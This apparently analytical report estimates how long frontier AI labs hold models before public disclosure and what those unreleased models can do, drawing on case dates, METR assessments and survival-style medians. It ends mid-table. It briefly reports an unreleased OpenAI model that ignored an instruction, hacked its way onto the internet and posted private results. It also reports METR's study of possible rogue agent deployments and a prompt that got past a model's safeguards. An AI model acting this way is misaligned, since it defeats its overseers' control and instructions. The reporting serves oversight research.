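# How far public knowledge of frontier AI trails the labs, and how many labs could match their results

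## What happens between a training run and its disclosure

Frontier models are the artificial intelligence models among the most capable in existence at a given date, whether or not anyone has released them. The companies that build them usually have a new model for weeks or months before the public learns what it can do. During that time, their staff test it, use it and decide who else may use it. People outside see only what the companies have shown, so their picture of the field is somewhat out of date. This report covers how far out of date it is and how many organisations have the computing power and know-how to build an equally capable model themselves.

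On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave its employees an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders learned that the model existed a month later, through a leak. They learned in detail what it could do only on 7 April, six weeks after employees got access, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a long report on its tests of the model. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic declined to release it to the general public largely for that reason.

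### The stages of a model's life

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining is the first long stage of setting them. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, and the model predicts each next fragment. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The text for Mythos Preview came from public web pages, public and private datasets, and the output of other models, and Anthropic discloses little else about it.

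Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The common legal thresholds for large models are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, roughly 30 and 300 times as much.

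After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then improve it through post-training, which includes further training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs. Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

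The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how much this later stage matters. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score per model. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, so two models can get comparable scores without having taken all the same tests. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Other factors may explain some of that difference, but it is large enough that the end of pretraining is a poor guide to when a company first had a given capability.

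Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which is built mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The scores are also less certain for the most capable models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars.

Testing starts before training ends. The developer examines snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training, and sometimes tests a version without safeguards to see what the model will do unrestrained. Then comes internal deployment, the company's use of the model in its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of this stage, noted that companies inform the public about a model's capabilities at or shortly after its release, and that outsiders could not tell whether models in internal use got the same scrutiny as released ones. The Mythos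 case provides a partial answer. Before staff across the company could use the model, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour to check that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had not done this for earlier Claude models.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a model internally and release it later, or never release it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, learned in 2026 of an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company had never released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

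Labs next share other models with a few outsiders. METR, Epoch AI and government bodies tested Mythos Preview before its announcement, and some customers had early access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic then offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners.

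General release means that anyone can use the model, usually through an app or a paid connection to the company's servers, though some of its abilities may still be restricted. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two as having the same weights. Fable 5 has filters that detect requests about hacking or biology and pass them to an older, weaker model, so the public got roughly the older model's performance on security tasks.

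A developer can go further and publish a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and retrain the open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. Companies often do this with models weaker than their best. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on the ECI, without publishing its weights.

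### Four kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean announcing that a model exists, describing what it can do, explaining how the company made it, or releasing the model itself. A company may do these together, in almost any order, or never.

Information about Mythos Preview became public in stages. Its existence was revealed on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an openly searchable data store, among nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. A detailed account of the model's abilities followed on 7 April. The method is still largely private. Anthropic wrote in April that human researchers had made the advance behind the model's unusual gains, but withheld the details as "research-sensitive", though it told its external reviewers more. The model never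 went on general release in that form.

In other cases, the public learned of a capability before the model was released. OpenAI described its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for nine months, until November. In the summer of 2025, the company had a model that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) observed that August that people knew about the result but the model would not be out for months.

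Labs could also sell a product without disclosing the model behind it. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. Customers would see the cheaper models improve but could not tell how good the private one was.

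Labs tend to keep their training methods private longest because these are worth the most to competitors. A rival can learn how to reproduce a result from an account of the training, but only that the result is possible from news that the model exists. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this as one reason for redacting much of a METR report on the company in November 2026. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

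### Two lags, and the events that define them

The disclosure lag is the time between a company having a capability and the public learning of it. Both halves of that definition need a date, and for a single model several dates will serve. The Mythos case gives these:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get an early version (24 February) | The press reveals that the model exists (26 March) | 30 days |
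| Staff get an early version (24 February) | Anthropic publishes its test results (7 April) | 42 days |
| Staff get an early version (24 February) | Anthropic releases a comparable model to everyone (9 June) | 105 days |
| Training ends (by 26 March, if the leaked draft was accurate) | Anthropic publishes its test results (7 April) | 12 days or more |
| Pretraining ends (no public date) | Anthropic publishes its test results (7 April) | More than 42 days |

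The longest dated interval is more than three times the shortest full one because the intervals measure different things. The first row shows when a newspaper reader could first have heard of the model, and the third shows when an ordinary programmer could first use something like it, though Fable 5 is a different model.

The fourth row matters because staff received an early snapshot in February, whereas most of the published results come from the final one. Anthropic may not have had the full documented capability on 24 February, in which case 42 days is too long. The true figure for that capability is probably between 12 and 42 days.

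Claims about older models have the same ambiguity. *How useful is the information you get*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before its release in March 2023. OpenAI's own figure is six months, which refers to the time it spent on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement. Redwood also holds that companies now release models fairly quickly once they finish training and evaluation. That may be right, but measuring from the end of evaluation leaves out much of the period in which staff already have the model.

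The catch-up lag is the time between one developer showing a capability level and another developer reaching it. Epoch's scores give a rough example. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150 points, on 7 August 2025. Google passed that score 103 days later with Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese company Z.ai passed it after eight months with GLM-5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 arrived after 109 days with 149.97 points, so on a strict reading Anthropic did not catch up until its next model, on day 182. That reading is hard to defend, because the margin of error on the Opus 4.5 score runs from 148 to 152.7, but it shows that the measured lag can depend heavily on the exact threshold chosen.

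These are all release dates, because Epoch lists models by the day the public got them, so disclosure lags affect the measured catch-up time. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. If Z.ai had its model for one month before releasing it, it reached GPT-5's level seven months after OpenAI's release. If OpenAI also had GPT-5 for three months before releasing it, Z.ai was ten months behind, counting from the day each company had its model. In general, that gap equals the time between the releases, plus the time the leader held its model, minus the time the follower held its own. When leaders hold models longer than followers do, release dates make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

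### Why the lag and the count go together

A forecaster who extrapolates from released models is predicting future releases, which trail what labs have internally. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month lag puts the forecast 3.5 points below the labs' best models, slightly more than the step from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. The error could grow if companies withhold the models that matter most. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views* who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. This is a small sample of opinion, though the participants know the field. The forecaster also needs to know how many organisations have a given capability, partly because that number affects the lag. A company can stay silent for as long as it likes if no one else has the capability, but if four rivals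 are at the same level, one of them may announce first.

Regulatory duties that start when a product goes on sale do not cover the earlier period when a company's own staff use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this period shapes everything after it, because companies use their best systems to build the next ones. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, which would still be a considerable effect from a model that the public could not use.

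The number of labs that could match a result determines how much a rule, or a company's own restraint, can achieve. AI Frontiers proposed treating the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders use a new model to repair weaknesses before attackers get anything similar. Project Glasswing works on this principle. The buffer lasts until the company releases its model or someone else releases an equal one, whichever comes first. This matters for current decisions. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) that staff at both companies feared some of their unreleased models were too dangerous to release.

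OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually because it feared the full model could cause harm. By the time it released the full model, alternatives were already available and those harms had not appeared. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that she doubted the gradual release had been very useful in that case, because the work was so easy to replicate.

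## Dating past cases to measure the disclosure lag

The Mythos case alone gives lags from 12 to 105 days, depending on which two events one measures between. To get a typical figure for the industry, an analyst has to use the same two events for every model and find a way to include models that are still secret, since leaving them out removes the longest lags.

### How to date a case

1. Choose the start and end events before looking at any dates. Otherwise it is tempting to use whichever events happen to have dates, and the intervals stop being comparable.
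2. Find a dated source for each event, preferably a document by the developer. Summaries lose precision: Redwood Research puts the results for Mythos Preview one month after internal deployment, while the dates Anthropic gives are 42 days apart.
3. Record the interval with its range. If a source gives only a month, the first and last days of that month set the limits.
4. If the end event has not happened, record the time so far as a minimum. Stop the clock on the last day for which there is evidence that the model was still undisclosed. Running it to the present would assume too much, because the model may have come out under another name.

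The lag ends on the day the developer published a detailed account of the model's abilities or opened the model to everyone, whichever came first. Detailed accounts count because DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's Mythos Preview were never opened to everyone, but both companies published long reports on them. News of a single result does not count. When OpenAI announces that an internal model has solved a famous problem, outsiders learn little about how well it writes software or finds security flaws.

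The disclosure lag can reasonably be measured from either of two events. The first is the end of training, which most published claims use, though companies often keep that date private. The second is the earliest evidence that the model was running inside the company, such as staff access, a result it produced or an incident it caused. A model can run once it is trained, so if only the date training ended is known, that date is used for both.

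### Four older cases

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. By one outside estimate, the team could have finished the paper four months sooner if it had worked on it as fast as possible after training the model. If so, training ended before about January 2020, and the lag between the end of training and publication was at least four months.

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had trained its 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher by December 2020 and published the paper a year later. The same estimate treats nine months of that delay as avoidable and about three as necessary for testing and writing. If testing and writing also took three months for GPT-3, OpenAI had the model for about seven months before publishing. That is a guess, so the table below keeps the minimum.

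GPT-4's seven months run from the end of pretraining, around August 2022, to its release in March 2023.

Redwood Research puts the lag for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed inside the company, to the release in September 2024. The true lag could be longer, because Q* may have been under way for some time before November, or shorter, because Q* may have been much less capable at that point than the finished o1. The press was writing about Q* that same November, so the public knew something of the project but waited ten months to learn what the method could do.

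### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates of any recent model. Staff got an early version on 24 February, and the detailed account was published 42 days later. Training ended between 24 February and 26 March, because a draft that leaked on 26 March announced a finished model.

The public never got Mythos Preview itself, since Anthropic describes its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as configurations of "a new large language model". Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, but the US government soon applied export controls to it after Amazon researchers found a prompt that got past its safeguards, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Someone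 who used Fable 5 on release day had waited 105 days from the start of staff access, while someone who missed the days before the suspension waited 127.

OpenAI has several times announced results from models it had not released. It announced its Mathematical Olympiad result on 19 July 2025, and AI Frontiers noted that the model behind it was still unreleased when GPT-5 came out on 7 August. It is unclear which later product, if any, was a release of that model, so we can only be sure that the lag was at least 19 days, though it was almost certainly much longer.

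In May 2026 OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a question from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July the company disclosed that, during internal use, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI had taken the model down, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, an article by the news site Transformer, puts this disclosure at least ten weeks after the incident and two months after the mathematical announcement. OpenAI must therefore have had the model running at least a week or so before it announced the result. Since the model was still unreleased in July, the gap between internal use and release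 was at least ten weeks.

OpenAI's next big release does not clearly mark the end of that case. On 1 August OpenAI said that an internal version of Astra, its next family of models, had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its new 'Astra' AI model made breakthroughs* (2026) mentions the May model separately, and nothing in OpenAI's announcement indicates that the two are the same. If they were, the lag would be just under four months.

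OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, 33 days after the mathematical results. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying users over the following days. The 33-day lag is also a minimum, this time because its start date is unknown. OpenAI had Astra before 1 August, since it had time to turn the ten arguments into papers and have the model write machine-checkable versions of the proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had demonstrated the model to politicians and regulators in Washington that week.

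The dates for Anthropic's internal models come from METR's assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published its report on 5 November, using codenames for the models. As The Indian Express reported, training finished in July for Model 2, in August–September for Model 3 and in September–October for Model 4, and all three were unreleased when the report came out.

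Four days later, Anthropic released two new versions of its top model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identified them as a variant of Model 3 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The lag between the end of training and release was 40 days if Model 3 finished training on September 30, and 100 days if it finished on August 1.

Model 4 was still internal at that point. Anthropic had published a score on its capability index for an "internal model" that Mowshowitz takes to be Model 4, but one score is not a detailed account. It is unclear what happened to Model 2. Even if its training ended on 31 July, Anthropic had held it for 97 days when METR reported.

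The table gives every lag in months. "Over" marks a minimum value, and a figure in brackets is the middle of a range.

| Model | Training ended | First sign of a working version | Detailed account or general release | Lag from end of training | Lag from first working version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Before about January 2020 | Same | May 2020 | Over 4 | Over 4 |
| Gopher | By December 2020 | Same | December 2021 | 12 | 12 |
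| GPT-4 | About August 2022 (pretraining) | Same | March 2023 | 7 | 7 |
| o1 | No date | November 2023 | September 2024 | – | 10 |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | No date | 19 July 2025 | None by 7 August 2025 | – | Over 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February to 26 March 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 0.4–1.4 (0.9) | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's unit distance model | No date | Ten weeks or more before July disclosure | None by July 2026 | – | Over 2.3 |
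| GPT-6 Astra | No date | Before 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | – | Over 1.1 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | Same | None by 5 November 2026 | Over 3.2 | Over 3.2 |
| Anthropic's Model 3 (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2) | August–September 2026 | Same | 9 November 2026 | 1.3–3.3 (2.3) | 1.3–3.3 (2.3) |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026 | Same | None by 9 November 2026 | Over 0.4 | Over 0.4 |

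### The median, with and without the minimum values

Seven of these models have some date for the end of training. A quick way to estimate the typical lag is to drop the three minimum values and take the median of the other four (0.9, 2.3, 7 and 12 months), which is 4.7 months.

This throws away useful information. Model 2's final lag is unknown, but it is more than 3.2 months, so it is longer than two of the four lags used for the median. In general, the longer a company holds a model, the more likely the model is to be undisclosed when someone draws up the list. Dropping undisclosed models therefore removes long lags more often than short ones and pulls the median down.

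Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which keeps each case in the count for as long as there is information about it and then lets it leave. Applied to the seven models, it works like this:

- Model 4 leaves first, because the evidence covers only 11 days. Six models remain.
- At 0.9 months Anthropic discloses Mythos Preview, one of the six. The share still undisclosed is 5/6.
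- At 2.3 months it discloses Model 3, one of the remaining five. The share falls to 5/6 × 4/5, or 2/3.
- Model 2 leaves the count at 3.2 months and GPT-3 at 4, which leaves two models.
- At 7 months OpenAI discloses GPT-4, one of those two. The share falls to 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3.

The share drops below one half at seven months, so that is the median. Keeping the minimum values has raised it from 4.7 months to 7. The same calculation for the other start event, and for the recent cases alone, gives:

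| Cases | Lag counted from | Median without minimum values | Median with minimum values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | End of training | 4.7 months | 7 months |
| All | First working version | 7 months | 7 to 10 months |
| 2025 and 2026 only | End of training | 1.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 2025 and 2026 only | First working version | 1.8 months | 2.3 months or more |

The recent rows matter most for current purposes, but they contain little data. Only two of their models, Mythos Preview and Model 3, have both a start and an end date, and the median of 2.3 months is the middle estimate for Model 3. METR gave a range for the end of Model 3's training, and the median varies from 1.3 to 3.3 months across that range. In the last row, exactly half of the models are still undisclosed after 2.3 months and the data end before that share falls further, so the data give a lower limit for the median but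 no upper limit.

The Olympiad model could change that row considerably. If OpenAI never released it or described it in detail, its lag had passed 16 months by December 2026. More than half of the recent models would then still count as undisclosed when the data end, so the method would give no median.

An estimate by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gives some outside support for a figure of this size. He guessed that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff he asked gave a similar median. His guess covers safety methods and training techniques as well as capabilities, and it excludes what he already hears through rumours. He was therefore estimating a different quantity, so the close agreement is partly luck.

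The disclosure lag probably did fall, from seven months or more in the older cases to two or three in the recent ones, but the data exaggerate the drop. For a model that finished training in August 2026, the full lag can be known by early December only if it was about four months or less. If Anthropic held a model from that month for as long as OpenAI held GPT-4, the model would so far appear in the data with only a minimum lag, or not at all.

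The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a model still secret after three months will become public at the same rate as the other models that stayed secret that long. If companies keep their most capable models secret longest, even the corrected medians are too low.

### When the released model is a different one

A lag between two dates is meaningful only if the company had the same capability on both. Developers keep training a model after staff start to use it, and they may remove abilities before release.

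A lag in the table can be too long or too short if the early version of a model differed from the released one. The 1.4-month lag for Mythos Preview is probably too long because the February version was an early one, and the same applies more strongly to Q* and o1. For Model 3, according to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version that was somewhat better at AI research than the one Anthropic released in November. The lag of about 2.3 months is therefore a minimum for AI research ability, but it is still right for most purposes because he considers the two versions reasonably close.

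One remedy is to measure the lag for an ability instead of a model. An evaluator would run the same test on an early internal version and on each later release, and the lag would end when a released model matched the early score, whatever that model was called. This would also settle cases like the Olympiad model, where the link between an internal model and a product is unclear. The evaluator would need access to the early version, which outsiders seldom have.

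### What "finished training" means

Announcements and press reports use "finished training" for at least two events, the end of pretraining and the completion of the final version after months of further training. These were far apart for GPT-4, so its lag is seven months counting from the end of pretraining but would be much shorter counting from the final version. For o1, the end of pretraining would be a misleading starting point, because the model's reasoning ability came from the reinforcement learning that followed.

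Even in the best-documented case, "finished training" is ambiguous. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the draft post leaked in March was headed "We have finished training a new AI model", but that Anthropic told journalists it was training and testing a new model. These statements may not conflict, since the company could have written the draft for a later date or regarded the remaining work as minor adjustment. But if the draft was written before training finished, training ended after 26 March and the estimated lag of at least 12 days is too long.

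The same article reported that an OpenAI model codenamed "Spud" had finished pretraining. That statement is more useful because it names the stage, but it can't be used as a case until someone knows which product Spud became. For Models 2 to 4, the press accounts refer to completed training runs without naming the stage. Model 3's 2.3 months is comparable with GPT-4's seven if METR meant pretraining, but if it meant the final version, Anthropic had a usable Model 3 for longer than the table suggests.

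### Cases that never come to light

Every model in the table is there because something made it public. DeepMind chose to publish a paper on Gopher, and OpenAI chose to advertise its mathematical results. Early news of Mythos got out by mistake. Models 2 and 4 appear only because Anthropic gave METR access, though it refused a few of METR's requests for data. The table would omit any model that never led to a publishable result, a leak or an audit, and such a model is likely to have a long lag.

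METR's report contains one hint of what may be missing, the Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released. The Indian Express gives its codename as "Unreleased 2022". Even if training ended on the last day of that year, nearly four years passed before METR's report. The model is not in the table because METR used a codename, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic had mentioned it before under another name.

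Adding this model to the seven with a training date leaves the median lag at seven months, but adding a second one like it would raise the median to twelve. So the figure for all cases could be badly wrong if the labs have kept even a couple of old models secret.

The choice of cases can also overstate the typical lag. Redwood Research picked GPT-4 and o1 as big examples of insiders knowing something early, so they are on the list because their lags were long. The list omits dozens of routine releases, many probably with short lags, because nobody had reason to reconstruct their history. A fairer sample would include every frontier model released in a given year and the date staff first used each one. Anthropic gave that date for Mythos Preview. If developers gave it for every model they released, anyone could calculate those lags by subtracting it from the release date, and only the lags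 for unreleased models would need estimating.

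## Estimating what companies hold but have not released

The dates in the last section show how long companies keep models private, but not how good those models are. The best evidence of capability comes from outside assessors whom a company has allowed to see its internal models or records. They can estimate how capable an unreleased model is and how fast its successors are improving. Companies also publish figures about their own models, but they choose which ones. A machine-checked proof establishes that a model's result is correct, but shows little about what else the model can do. Leaks and staff accounts often come first but are the least reliable evidence of capability.

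### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on any company's unreleased models is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores for internal models, measures of training compute, headcount, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

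*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither tried the unreleased models itself nor asked to. The benchmark scores were therefore Anthropic's own. METR decided how to analyse the scores and could question the researchers who understood them best. It also knew when most Anthropic employees got access to each model, so it could place models that were never released on the same timeline as the released ones.

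The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing this against the interviews and the private data, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some of the team disagreed, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

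The range from 1.3 to 3 is a better guide than the confidence interval, which accounts only for error in each model's score, not for the choice of models or, more importantly, the shape of the scale. The index treats the probability that a model succeeds at a task as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Test results show which tasks are harder, but only roughly by how much. Spacing the hardest tasks further apart makes recent models' gains look larger. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

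Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Either way, 1.4 is probably a safer starting point than 1.9 for a company we have no inside evidence about.

METR said it could have overestimated the acceleration, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate afterwards look fast, and because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. It could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some of the growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply scaled up its training compute faster than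 before. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

### What released models alone would suggest

Someone who had only the released models could have reached a different conclusion from the same index. Anthropic fitted a trend line to eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that scores rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only 1.0 point above it. This looks like one exceptional model followed by a return to the trend.

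A single jump can easily look like faster growth. A year of the old trend plus one jump of 5.8 points would give a total gain of 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual 13.6. METR's multiplier of 1.9 implies a gain of about 25.8 points, so by this simple calculation the Mythos jump accounts for a little under half of the extra growth.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the single-jump account was defensible for public models, but argues that nobody can maintain it after adding the internal ones. Those models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with different subsets of the models and finds that a compromise fits quite well, combining a jump at Mythos with growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

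Model 2 had been unreleased for more than three months when METR reported. On the chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay infers from the matching dates that each pair is two versions of one pretrained model, and puts the difference at about three weeks of progress. If this is right, the public may have got something very close to Model 2 under another name, and the lag of over 3.2 months in the last section may overstate how long Model 2's abilities stayed private.

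### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave the same reason in public. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

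Mowshowitz infers that the private evidence for acceleration is stronger than the public evidence. METR's description only partly supports this. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. A small number of METR's requests for data also failed, so even the full report would have had gaps. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

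Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a public version can differ from a private one. In the public version, which covers February to July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5.

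Another weakness of the August report as a guide to unreleased models is that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to register further improvement. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

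Even so, the report contained a good deal that Anthropic did not have to publish, some of it unflattering. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

### Four companies' internal models in early 2026

METR had tested unreleased models directly earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May. The access included the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing.

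METR's assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview during that period, and the public first heard of it ten days after the assessment ended, so METR was presumably examining at least one model whose existence was still secret.

METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. This finding is useful because it puts both an upper and a lower bound on the models' capabilities. Most other evidence provides only a lower bound, by showing that an unreleased model can do a particular thing.

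The report covered all four companies in the same month, which would have made it ideal for comparing them, but METR tried not to invite such comparisons. It also let any company leave the project without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The four could redact private information but had no right to approve the final report. METR admitted that it needed good relations with them and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to the assessment.

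The findings were also 64 days old when they became public, and by then Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview in detail. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public launch. Regular assessments have an advantage for estimating unreleased capability because their timing does not depend on when the company launches a model.

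### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

A company can also publish a measurement of a model it has not released. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed how well the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards predict text. He did so partly to support a proposal for common limits on development.

The measure is log-perplexity. An evaluator takes text the model did not see in training, splits it into N fragments called tokens, and records the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

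GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, was the first to produce major results when OpenAI gave it open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Those increases look small compared with the differences in what the models can do. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

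Log-perplexity can help outsiders estimate what a company holds because OpenAI can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before months of further training. OpenAI's chart included an unreleased model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. The public therefore learned that OpenAI had a pretrained model better at prediction than any it had released, and roughly how much better, but not what that model can do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, and wrote that he does not know what they will be.

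The chart also shows OpenAI's scores barely moving between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training, especially the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection in a reply on 4 December, which also gave some training compute figures. He listed log-perplexity alongside AECI scores for the same models. The table uses the numbers in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply.

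| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
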